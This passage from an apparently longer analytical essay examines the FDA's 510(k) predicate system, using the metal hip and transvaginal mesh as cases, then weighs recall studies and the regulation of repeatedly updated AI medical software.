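Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have exposed the fault, because the ASR's revision rate in the Australian registry was visibly high after only nine months. But a registry has far more patients than a trial. Suppose a trial had given 150 people an ASR and 150 a standard hip. After five years, at revision rates of 13% and 3%, about 20 people with an ASR and 5 with a standard hip would have needed revision, a difference that would be hard to overlook. If the rates after one year were 2% and 1%, the trial would have recorded about three revisions against one or two, too few to support any conclusion.

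A one-year trial could therefore have missed the problem unless it also measured metal in patients' blood. Redberg also told the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013) that devices can get premarket approval without randomised trials, and she wanted them to have both. Another metal-on-metal hip, the Cormet resurfacing system, went through premarket approval. Its labelling, in Innolitics' *CORMET HIP RESURFACING SYSTEM*, advises against use in women of childbearing age because nobody knew how metal ions might affect a fetus. The reviewers evidently took metal debris seriously, but did not treat it as a reason to keep every metal-on-metal hip off the market.

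Premarket approval would probably have improved the chances of catching the fault in time, since reviewers would have had to consider results from patients with the complete hip. But they might still have missed it if they hadn't required a long enough follow-up.

### From hernias to the pelvic floor

Surgeons have used mesh to repair abdominal hernias since the 1950s. According to FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011), gynaecologists began placing hernia mesh through the abdomen in the 1970s to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel sags into the vagina. In the 1990s they also began inserting mesh through the vagina, both for prolapse and for stress urinary incontinence, which is leakage during physical activity. At first they cut hernia mesh to shape themselves. Surgeons were therefore already using hernia mesh for these conditions before manufacturers asked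 the FDA to clear products designed to treat them.

In November 1996, the FDA cleared ProteGen, under the name "Surgical Fabrics", for uses that included supporting the urethra and repairing prolapse. Boston Scientific named five predicates, one of which was Mersilene, a polyester mesh for hernias. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. The public summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *SURGICAL FABRICS*, mentions only tests that compared the new material with the old ones. Trust the Evidence's *Trans Vaginal Mesh, Part 1* adds that the company relied on a 90-day study in rats and on the material's use in cardiovascular implants.

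Laboratory tests can show that a mesh is strong enough and not toxic to tissue, but they show much less about how the vaginal wall will heal over it. The FDA's 2011 review suggests how much placement matters. When surgeons placed prolapse mesh through the vagina, it wore through the vaginal wall, a complication called erosion, in about 10% of women within 12 months. When they placed it through the abdomen, the median rate was 4% within 23 months.

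In October 1997, less than a year after the FDA cleared ProteGen, the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon submitted its Tension Free Vaginal Tape (TVT) for review, with ProteGen as the only predicate. TVT was made of polypropylene and ProteGen of a collagen-impregnated material, but according to the summary on Innolitics, the two were technologically the same because both were meshes that support the urethra. The summary mentions "clinical evaluations" of TVT but gives no results. The FDA cleared TVT in January 1998, after 90 days.

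Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling on 17 March 1999. The stated reason, quoted by Akre (2016) in *ProteGen*, was that there had been more erosion and reopened wounds than expected and the sling did not appear to work as intended. Heneghan and Jefferson (2023), in *Trans vaginal mesh. Part 1*, put the number of recalled devices at 20,000 and cite a 1999 study in which the mesh had eroded in half of 34 women. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all users, but the finding was ample reason to investigate.

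ProteGen's recall did not undo TVT's clearance or prevent makers from using TVT as a predicate. Akre, whose news site covers harm from mesh, reports that the FDA made no effort to look more closely at the devices whose clearances traced back to ProteGen. Prolapse kits, which combined mesh with insertion tools, followed in 2004. According to *Vaginal Mesh for Prolapse*, their predicates were slings and hernia mesh.

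### How far the clearances spread

Two groups at Oxford have traced these chains, in opposite directions. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, worked forwards from Mersilene and ProteGen. They searched FDA documents for those two devices' clearance numbers, then for the numbers of the devices they found, and so on. They found 61 related devices and no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of them.

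They also checked when trials appeared. A 2016 review had collected 37 randomised trials that compared prolapse repair with and without grafts such as mesh, and the group could match 29 of 33 mesh products to an FDA clearance. No trial of these products came out before the clearance. The median delay was five years, and the longest was 14. The missing trials are no less of a concern because the search will have missed some devices, especially withdrawn ones, or because Heneghan was an expert witness in a lawsuit over a medical device.

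Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, took all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, for hernias or other uses, and traced their predicates back as far as the records allowed. They found a network of 477 devices with 771 links. The new meshes typically named one predicate each, but they had a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. Of the 74 new meshes with predicates on record, 52 led back to a product from before 1976, and the rest could not be traced that far because records were missing.

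Zargar and Carr also report that 97% of the earlier devices descend from six old meshes. This figure is probably too high, because they appear to have added up the descendants of each mesh, which counts a device twice if it descends from two of them. The concentration is still striking, since Mersilene alone had 183 descendants.

The network's table of prolific ancestors lists eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Zargar and Carr looked for public evidence on all eleven and found no clinical data for any. Most had no public summary, so the FDA may hold unpublished evidence.

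Their most quoted result is that 12 of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of three earlier meshes that had been recalled over faults in design or materials that caused serious harm. The three were the Composix Kugel and two versions of PROCEED, and five of the new meshes descended from all of them. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before the recalls, and the predicates for new meshes were on average 4.5 years old. A mesh can therefore become a predicate at about the age when its faults are discovered, or earlier.

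ProteGen is not among the three, possibly because the online recall records do not go back to 1999. It appears in the network as "Surgical Fabrics", with 103 descendants, so counting it as a recalled device would probably raise the 16% considerably.

### The end of mesh for prolapse

In 2008 the FDA warned of serious complications from mesh placed through the vagina, but called them rare. FDA staff withdrew that description in 2011. The agency had received 1,503 reports of injury, death or malfunction in prolapse repairs over three years, more than five times as many as in the previous three. Growing use and publicity could explain part of the increase. Firmer evidence came from 110 studies with 11,785 women, which found an erosion rate of 10%. More than half of the women whose non-absorbable mesh eroded needed surgery to cut it out, and some needed two or three more operations.

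About 300,000 American women had prolapse surgery in 2010. The industry estimated that a third of the operations used mesh and that surgeons inserted it through the vagina in three-quarters of those, so about 75,000 women received mesh that way. If 10% of them had an erosion within a year, that would be about 7,500 women.

In January 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers of surgical mesh to study their products in patients. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of these orders and found that the manufacturer stopped selling the device instead in 79 cases and changed its stated use in 26. Only 11 orders led to studies, which the manufacturers merged into seven, and none of those had reported outcomes by March 2017. Without such studies, we will probably never know whether most of the withdrawn meshes did more good than harm.

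The FDA moved mesh for vaginal prolapse repair into class III in January 2016 and gave makers until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. Boston Scientific and Coloplast applied for three products. In February 2019, an advisory panel recommended requiring that the mesh work better than repair with the patient's own tissue after 36 months and be comparably safe. The data did not show this, and on 16 April 2019 the FDA refused approval and ordered both companies to stop selling the products. There is still no FDA-approved mesh on the market for this operation.

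Premarket approval stopped prolapse mesh 17 years after the FDA cleared the first product for that use. It might have done so at the start, because the harm was easier to detect than the harm from the metal hip. In a trial with 200 women in the mesh group, a 10% erosion rate would mean about 20 erosions in the first year, compared with none in a group without mesh. ProteGen's harm would also have been easier to detect if its real erosion rate was anywhere near the one in the study of 34 women.

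But the FDA might have judged the harm acceptable. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a randomised trial of 389 women in which repair with mesh succeeded in 61% after one year, compared with 35% for traditional repair. Mesh also led to more bladder injuries and bleeding. A regulator that looked only at the first year could reasonably have approved mesh, with warnings. At 36 months, however, studies that Boston Scientific and Coloplast completed after the ban found similar effectiveness and safety with and without mesh. The FDA kept its position because of the added risk of erosion.

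### Descent from a faulty product does not prove a fault

In 2019, a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic objected to reports that the FDA had found the mesh itself defective. The order covered one operation, and surgeons could keep using mesh for incontinence or placing it through the abdomen. This affects how we read the family trees, because ProteGen's closest descendants are among the incontinence slings.

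TVT's record is much better than that of ProteGen, the recalled product that was its only predicate, so a device does not always inherit its predicate's faults. In 2011 the FDA's advisers concluded that trials lasting up to a year had established the safety and effectiveness of multi-incision slings, the group to which TVT belongs. Mesh slings worked in about 70% to 80% of women, and erosion averaged about 2% after a year. Surgery without mesh does not carry the risk of erosion, and fewer studies lasted longer than a year.

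TVT probably did not share the features that made ProteGen fail. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) explains that meshes that look alike on a form can differ in pore size, weave and coating. If a hernia patch fails because a plastic ring inside it breaks, a descendant without a ring cannot fail in that way. A loose test of similarity makes it easier to clear a device that differs from a safe predicate. Because it allows such differences, it also makes descent from a dangerous predicate weaker evidence of danger.

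Later meshes in the chain did rely on ProteGen's clearance. Once the FDA had accepted a mesh for use through the vagina based on laboratory comparisons, later makers could cite that decision instead of testing the new use in patients. Skipping those tests turned out fairly well for slings but badly for prolapse mesh. Because there were no trials, nobody knew in advance how either would turn out.

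The hip was a different kind of failure. Its earliest predicates also had metal-on-metal joints and had failed, so an inherited weakness is plausible. But the ASR did much worse than other hips of its time, and the effects of ball size and stem suggest that its combination of parts added to the problem. Checking each predicate's recall history would not have revealed this, but a trial of the complete hip might have.

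The two Oxford studies do not establish that recall history is a useful warning about new meshes, though it could be. Zargar and Carr counted how many new meshes had a recalled ancestor, but they did not compare the performance of those meshes with that of similar meshes without one.

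## Are devices with troubled predecessors recalled more often?

Devices whose predicates were recalled are more likely to be recalled themselves. Whether they inherit their predicates' faults is much less clear, because the same pattern would appear if some kinds of device fail more often than others, or if regulators watch some kinds more closely.

### What counts as a recall

A recall is an action to correct or remove a device that breaks FDA rules. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, which Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, defines as follows:

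- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death.
- **Class II:** the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- **Class III:** the device is not likely to cause harm.

The numbers run the opposite way to the classes of device, where class III is the riskiest.

Recalls in the same class can differ greatly. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) lists a class II recall of two lasers that lacked a required danger symbol, and another of 287,892 sutures after a packaging fault compromised their sterility. DePuy's recall of the ASR hip was also class II, so a study of only class I recalls would leave it out.

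Devices can also do harm without a recall. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that Bayer withdrew its Essure sterilisation device from sale without a formal recall. In the injury and malfunction reports that Maisel analysed, only 30% of the deaths linked to 510(k) devices involved a recalled device. Such reports are incomplete and do not prove that the device caused the death, but they suggest that recalls are a poor measure of total harm.

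### Do most serious recalls come from the 510(k) route?

Maisel analysed 48,402 clearances from 1996 to 2009 for the Institute of Medicine. He also found that 3,132 clearances, some from outside that period, had at least one recall between 2003 and 2009. Among devices cleared from 2003 to 2009, 1.6% had a recall within a year and 8.5% within six years. Manufacturing errors caused 28.8% of the recalls and design faults 28.4%. A better comparison with the predicate might catch some of the design faults, but it would not catch manufacturing errors.

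The best-known figure in this debate comes from *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011), which examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through the 510(k) route and given 21 (19%) premarket approval. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the system needed reform.

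But most recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if those devices were unusually safe, because nearly all devices take the 510(k) route. Dubin and colleagues counted 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared this way from 2008 to 2017, and 310 that received premarket approval. If the proportions were similar in the earlier period, devices with premarket approval made up about 1% of devices but 19% of the most serious recalls.

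Dubin and colleagues also allowed for how long each device had been on the market. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the rate of first recalls of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate for class I recalls alone. After nine years, about 32% of devices with premarket approval had been recalled, compared with 13% of 510(k) devices.

The FDA reserves full review mainly for high-risk products such as pacemakers, so this comparison does not show that full review makes devices worse. The two groups also count devices differently. A significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new clearance, so the changed version counts as another device. A change to a device with premarket approval is a supplement to the original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* counted 10,776 supplements to 373 original devices, or about 29 each. One "device"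 in this group may therefore include many versions, and a fault in any of them counts against the original.

Neither set of figures shows whether a given 510(k) device would have been safer after a full review. The most relevant cases are probably the 13 high-risk devices that *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* identifies among Zuckerman's 80, because they were in the class meant for premarket approval. But the paper cautions that even for those devices, the trials might have been too small to reveal the faults.

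More recent evidence also suggests that full review misses many problems. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices given premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main studies behind the approvals had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

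### The number, age and recalls of predicates

Researchers have to compare 510(k) devices with one another to find out whether predicates matter. Maisel found more recalls among devices with six to ten predicates than among those with one to five. He warned against concluding that using multiple predicates is unsafe, because a submission that names many predicates often covers many products, any of which could be recalled.

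Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018 in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*. Of these devices, 4,007 (11.4%) had a class I or II recall by the end of 2020. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many percentage points each characteristic of the predicates added to the chance of a recall.

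The largest reported effect was for devices with three or more predicates under recall at the time. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls, a large difference given the average recall rate of 11.4%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 15.8 points. Such devices made up only 0.8% of the sample, or about 280, so even if the predicates caused the whole difference, they would explain only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

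The other effects were smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates was associated with a recall risk 1.25 percentage points higher. This fits both the concern about split predicates and Maisel's more ordinary explanation that submissions with more predicates cover more products.

When the newest predicate was one standard deviation older, the risk of recall was 0.8 points lower. Faults in an older predicate have had more time to show up, which is an argument against the FDA's 2018 plan to steer makers towards newer predicates. But older predicates may also be more common for simple devices that hardly change and seldom fail.

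A comment published in *JAMA* that May, *Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance* (2023), noted that the study relied on an algorithm. The FDA does not publish a structured list of each device's predicates, so Everhart and colleagues used software to find the clearance numbers in the public summaries. Software can misread an old scan, or mistake a device that the summary merely mentions for a predicate. In a similar project, Pai had to leave out summaries from before 2003 because the scanned text was too garbled.

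Random errors of this kind would usually make a real association look weaker. Errors that are more common in long summaries could make it look stronger, because complicated devices would appear to have more predicates than they do. The finding on the number of predicates is therefore more vulnerable to these errors than the finding on their age.

### Class I recalls in the same family

Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had class I recalls, the most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate with a class I recall of its own. Of the 104 devices that had served as predicates, 50 had at least one descendant with a class I recall.

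These percentages mean little without a comparison group, so the researchers built one from matched predicates. Devices whose predicate had a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as devices in the comparison group to have one themselves. The 95% confidence interval is 3.6 to 11.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The risk to any one device is still low. In Dubin's sample, 0.8% of 510(k) devices had a class I recall within two to twelve years. If that were the risk in the comparison group, the risk for devices with a recalled predicate would be 6.4 times as high, or about 5%. In Herper (2023), *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA made a similar point, saying that there had been fewer than 150 recalls in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the route. This sets five years of recalls against decades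 of clearances. It is still a fair description of the overall risk, but it does not explain why the recalls cluster in families.

According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases, reviewers had no recall to consider, just as they had none when they cleared TVT 14 months before the ProteGen recall. The faults may well have existed by then, but nobody had found them or acted on them. A ban on recalled predicates would therefore have stopped only a minority of these clearances.

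Eric Henry, who advises device makers at the law firm King & Spalding, raised this objection in an interview with Schmitt (2023) in *Expert*. He added that companies usually correct the fault behind a recall, and that the fault may have come from a later change to the predicate, so the newer device might never have had it. Henry's clients have an interest in keeping the route open, but he is right that a recall somewhere in a family of devices does not prove that a fault was passed on. He still advised makers to monitor their predicates for problems after their own devices go on sale.

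### Why recalls might run in families

A new infusion pump could inherit a faulty alarm from its predicate. But even without inherited faults, devices with recalled predicates would be recalled more often if some types of device were riskier than others, because a device and its predicate are nearly always of similar types.

Suppose the FDA clears 1,000 complex devices, of which 20% will be recalled, and 1,000 simple ones, of which 5% will be. Each group's predicates were recalled at the same rate as the group, and a predicate's recall has no effect on its successor. Then 250 devices have a recalled predicate, 200 complex and 50 simple, and about 17% of them will be recalled. Of the 1,750 devices with clean predicates, only about 12% will be. A recalled predicate appears to raise the risk by more than 40%, but the whole difference arises because devices with recalled predicates are more often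 complex.

Real differences between device types are larger. In Dubin's data, 3.4% of 510(k) devices in anaesthesia had a class I recall, compared with 0.1% in orthopaedics. Even within one specialty, Dhawan and colleagues found recalls for 4% of lasers and similar devices but 11% of surgical meshes and tissue grafts. Kadakia's 6.4-fold result therefore depends heavily on how closely the comparison devices matched those with troubled predecessors.

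Makers often use their own earlier products as predicates, so a badly run factory could lead to recalls of both the old and new devices. A maker that discovers a bad component may also recall every model that contains it, old and new. Maisel's figures are consistent with these explanations. Special 510(k)s, the shorter applications a maker can use for small changes to its own device, made up 34% of the clearances with recalls but only 22% of those without.

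Closer scrutiny could have a similar effect. After a serious recall, the FDA, doctors and the manufacturer may all watch related devices more carefully and find faults they would have missed in other devices. In *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024) found that American manufacturers made 81% of recalled devices but 70% of the others. They suspect that more frequent inspections and the threat of lawsuits explain part of the difference.

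A more direct test of inheritance would check whether a device and its predicate were recalled for the same reason. The evidence on this is limited. According to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, one of the strongest associations in Everhart's study was with predicate recalls in the "miscellaneous" category, which does not identify any fault that the new device could share. Pai compared insulin pumps that had class I recalls with pumps still on sale and found that their descriptions were not very similar. This is mildly reassuring, but two pumps with quite different descriptions can share a faulty valve.

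Inheritance probably explains some of the association, since successors do reuse parts and designs. The studies do not tell us how much.

### Could the FDA use the pattern anyway?

A warning sign can help predict recalls even if nobody knows why it works. Zhalechian and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on about 32,000 clearances from 2008 to 2020 to predict which devices would be recalled. It used only information available when the maker applied, including the age and recall history of the predicates. Given one device that was recalled and one that wasn't, the final model gave the recalled device a higher risk score 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

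Recent recalls of a device's predicates predicted its own recall better than older ones did, perhaps because makers had not yet had time to correct the faults. A mismatch between the product codes of a device and its predicates was not among the 15 best predictors. Lefkovich and Rothenberg had used changes in these codes to trace predicate creep in the da Vinci robot. Either this kind of creep adds little to the risk of recall, or the codes are too crude to show the changes that matter.

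The researchers then designed a rule with two cut-off points. The FDA would accept devices below the lower one and reject those above the upper one after only a brief check, and its reviewers would examine the rest in full. The researchers chose the cut-offs to minimise a weighted sum of two errors, accepting devices that later have a recall and rejecting devices that never do. In their main example, they also required that reviewers examine no more than about 60% of applications. The results for that example work out as follows:

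| Predicted risk of recall | Decision | Devices per 1,000 | Of these, later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Accept | 284 | 9 |
| 6% to 17.7% | Full review by FDA staff | 595 | 60 |
| Above 17.7% | Reject | 121 | 34 |

The rule would reduce reviewers' workload by about 40% and keep out about a third of the devices that were later recalled. Zhalechian and colleagues estimate that it would save $1.7 billion a year in replacement costs. They assume that reviewers would clear every device in the middle group, as they actually did, so more careful reviews could improve the result.

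However, the rule would also reject 87 devices per 1,000 that never had a recall, more than two for every recalled device it rejects. The researchers consider the harm to patients minimal because a nearly identical device, such as the predicate, is usually still on sale. This is less convincing when the rule rejects a device because of its predicate's recalls, since the predicate may be the more dangerous of the two and the rejected device may correct the fault. The savings estimate also leaves out the cost of these rejections to manufacturers.

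The test was easier than real use would be, because the FDA would have to predict the recalls of future devices from past ones. The researchers divided the clearances at random, so the model learned from some devices newer than those it was tested on. They did this because recalls are uncommon and their frequency varies from year to year. The data also contained only devices that the FDA had cleared.

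Makers would probably adapt as well. They have some freedom in choosing predicates, so a company could improve its device's score by naming a predicate with a clean record, without changing the device. Zhalechian and colleagues suggest publishing the main risk factors, keeping the exact cut-offs secret, and updating the model regularly.

Giving high-scoring devices a closer review, as they also propose, would be safer than rejecting them. Everhart wants makers that rely on a recalled predicate to explain why their device does not have the same problem. Reviewers could then ask for tests of that fault, which would be more informative than a score based on the device's predecessors.

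## Learning software in medicine: frequent updates and gradual decline

A software maker can retrain a program on last month's patients and send the new version to every hospital that uses it, while a new hip implant takes years to design and make, so a program can go through dozens of versions in the lifetime of one implant. If a regulator approves each version because it is about as good as the one before, small losses in performance could add up within a few years.

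By 5 December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. About 78% of them are for radiology. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports that the FDA authorised 168 in 2024, 159 through 510(k) and nine through the *de novo* route.

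### Predecessors that did a different job

Many AI devices have predicates that contain no AI. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) studied AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third had a direct predicate without AI. The share was similar in 2024, when 50 of the 141 different predicates did not use AI.

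Such a comparison can still be useful. If radiologists had to outline a tumour by hand in the older program and the new one draws the outline itself, reviewers can check the new outline against the hand-drawn one. But a program that learned from examples may fail on patients who were rare among those examples, and reviewers can't tell from the older program's record whether it will.

The predicates of AI devices are also young. Their median age in 2024 was 2.2 years, compared with about 4.4 years in Shapiro's sample of 510(k) clearances. New generations of AI devices therefore seem to follow each other about twice as fast, and the faults of a typical predicate have had about half as long to appear.

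*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the chains of earlier products behind the approval of 98 programs that help radiologists sort scans, detect abnormalities or make diagnoses. Most of the chains were orderly. All 67 programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue go back to one product from Viz.AI, and six that detect spots on the lungs go back to an older program with the same function.

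The other 25 programs, which help with diagnosis, descend from two devices. One, OsteoDetect, finds broken bones. The FDA cleared Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, by comparing it with OsteoDetect. Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast programs. Another bone program was the predicate for software that detects a collapsed lung, and a breast ultrasound program was the predicate for software that looks for coronary artery disease.

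A fracture detector can't set the standard for a cancer detector. Even if OsteoDetect found 90% of fractures, a reviewer could not judge from that whether missing 10% of cancers is acceptable. The evidence for Transpara had to come from tests on mammograms. The predicate mainly gave its maker a faster route, as with the tumour test that descended from a drug test. Comparing Transpara with later breast programs makes more sense because the task is the same, but outsiders would have trouble checking the comparisons. For 56 of the 98 programs, the public summary did not explain how the maker had established the right answer for each test image.

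### Were only three devices tested on patients?

Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

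The researchers could have missed tests of the other 1,354 devices, because they relied heavily on trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries and did not systematically look for unregistered studies. They found publications for 12 of 1,357 devices, while Youssef and colleagues, who also searched makers' websites, found them for 13 of 98. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on research that found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 AI devices (56%) at the time of clearance.

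Most of this testing probably uses stored images. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, about 69% of devices had a retrospective analysis of clinical data and 9% had a formal trial. The remaining 23% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to the predicate. Four of the seven devices that used the shorter application for small changes to a maker's own device reported no clinical testing.

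Accuracy on stored images is a sensible first test, because a program that can't find strokes won't help stroke patients. But it isn't enough to show that patients benefit. An earlier generation of mammography software improved detection in researchers' evaluations, yet later studies found limited benefit to women, partly because doctors used it differently in practice. The figure of three in 1,357 is therefore a fair measure of how rarely anyone has publicly checked the results for patients, but not of how much testing makers do.

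Recalls provide little evidence either way. A 2025 study cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 6% of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with nearly half of the recalls in the first year after clearance. If no device was recalled more than once, about 3% were recalled within a year, compared with the 1.6% Maisel found for 510(k) devices in general. But Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault, and if a program that used to find 88% of strokes now finds 84%, the additional misses look the same as the ones it always made.

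### How often do makers update their AI?

Retraining has been rare so far, at least in public records. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, grouped 567 FDA authorisations into 416 devices and looked for new versions from the same maker. They found updates for 101 devices, typically 17 months after the previous authorisation. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Makers reported retraining on new data for only six devices.

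The true number is probably higher, because another 22 devices reported unspecified improvements to their algorithms, and changes too small to require a new clearance would not appear. Still, the FDA had traditionally required makers to "lock" a program after clearance, and each significant change needed a new application. Makers had more to gain from applying to sell a new feature than from applying to make an old one slightly more accurate.

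Retraining can also make a model worse at its original hospital. The same researchers trained models to detect a collapsed lung at three American hospitals, then retrained each one on 5,000 X-rays from another hospital. They measured how often a model rated an X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than one without, so guessing would score 50%. A model from the National Institutes of Health scored 64.5% at a Boston hospital. Retraining on Boston's X-rays raised this to 88.3%, but the model's score at its original hospital fell from 83.5% to 69.1%.

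Across all six pairings, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by an average of 7.5 points and lowered it at the old one by 17.6. A maker that tested the new version only in Boston would have reported a large improvement. Mixing in some of the old X-rays would probably have limited the drop at the old hospital.

### Two ways for approved versions to get worse

Drug researchers have a standard method, the non-inferiority test, for showing that a new treatment is about as good as an old one. Giving patients a placebo may be unethical if an effective drug already exists, and a new drug that works no better may still be worth having because it is cheaper or has milder side effects. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so researchers choose a margin *δ*, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept, and check whether the data rule out a loss that large.

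Let *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>ref</sub> be the true success rates of the new product and its reference. The test begins by assuming that the new product is unacceptable:

*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>ref</sub> ≤ −*δ*

The product passes if the data make this assumption implausible. If *d* is the measured difference and *s* its standard error, a common rule requires *d* − 1.645*s* to be greater than −*δ*. A product that is worse by exactly *δ* then has a 5% chance of passing, and a product that is worse by more has a smaller chance.

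Performance can decline over a series of such tests because new versions really are worse, but by less than the margin, or because a test happens to approve a version that is worse by more than the margin. These two causes need different remedies.

**True losses inside the margin.** Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and a new version of a program finds 78% of cancers where the old one found 80%. The rule allows this real loss because it is smaller than the margin. If the maker tries each version on 1,000 cancer patients, the new one has about a 50% chance of passing. With 10,000 patients each, it is almost certain to pass. Larger trials therefore do not prevent this decline and can speed it up. If the new version becomes the reference for the next one, the losses accumulate as they did in the ten-step example.

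Approved versions gradually get worse only if the versions that makers propose tend to be worse. A test with a 5-point margin blocks most versions that are 8 points worse but none that are 8 points better, so if proposals were equally likely to be better or worse, the approved versions would tend to improve. Makers sometimes have reasons to propose worse versions, such as replacing an expensive measurement with a cheaper one.

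**Chance approvals.** Suppose the new version is worse by the full 5 points, so it should fail. It still has a 5% chance of passing because the test patients happened to suit it. That risk may be tolerable once, but if a maker proposes 20 versions this bad and tests each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Stricter tests would reduce this risk. If each of the 20 versions had only a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes would be at most 5%.

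Drug companies seldom have this problem with a single product, because a trial takes years and costs a great deal. A software maker that retrained every month could make 20 attempts in under two years. Reusing the same test patients would make the problem worse, because the maker would gradually learn what works on those particular patients.

### A maker with many proposals

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated different rules for approving such updates. The FDA had just proposed letting makers update AI devices under a plan agreed in advance, but had not specified how to decide which updates to accept. Emerson had also worked on the drug trial simulations described earlier.

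In their model, a maker proposes a new version at regular intervals. The maker may change anything, and may propose worse versions by accident or on purpose. Feng and colleagues point out that drug makers have sometimes changed products to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors. After each proposal, new patients provide more data, and an automatic rule decides whether to approve any of the waiting versions.

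The program sorts patients into those with a disease and those without. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. The second condition is meant to prevent changes that bring no benefit, but a maker can get around it by lowering one measure to raise the other.

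Four of the policies that Feng and colleagues tested are simple:

- Keep the first version forever.
- Approve every update.
- Test each update against the latest approved version, with a 5% chance of error.
- Test each update against the first version, with a 5% chance of error.

The other two policies limit the number of bad approvals. An approval counts as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved before it. Each new version must therefore pass a comparison with all of them, starting with the oldest, and is rejected at the first failure. If the tests make no errors, neither measure can fall more than 5 points below the best level that an approved version has reached, so true losses inside the margin can't add up to more than that.

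To limit chance approvals, both policies use a budget for errors. Under the stricter one, each proposal *t* receives a small allowance *α<sub>t</sub>*. A bad version can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most *α<sub>t</sub>*. The expected number of bad approvals is therefore at most the sum of the allowances. Feng and colleagues kept this sum at or below 0.2 over any window of 15 rounds, which means at most one bad approval in every five windows on average. If the budget were divided evenly, each proposal's allowance would be 1.3% instead of 5%.

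When a test drops out of the window, the maker gets back the allowance it used on that test. Without a window, the budget would eventually run out, and the maker could never get anything approved under the rule again.

The more lenient policy rewards real progress. It limits the ratio

expected bad approvals / (1 + expected number of proven improvements)

to 0.2. A proven improvement is an approved version that has also shown itself better than the last such version, with no margin for losses. If a maker achieves four of these within a window, the limit rises from 0.2 bad approvals to 1. Ordinary approvals do not count towards the reward, because a maker could collect as many as it liked by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

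### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, each version the maker proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the version then in use, but two in a row left the program worse on both measures.

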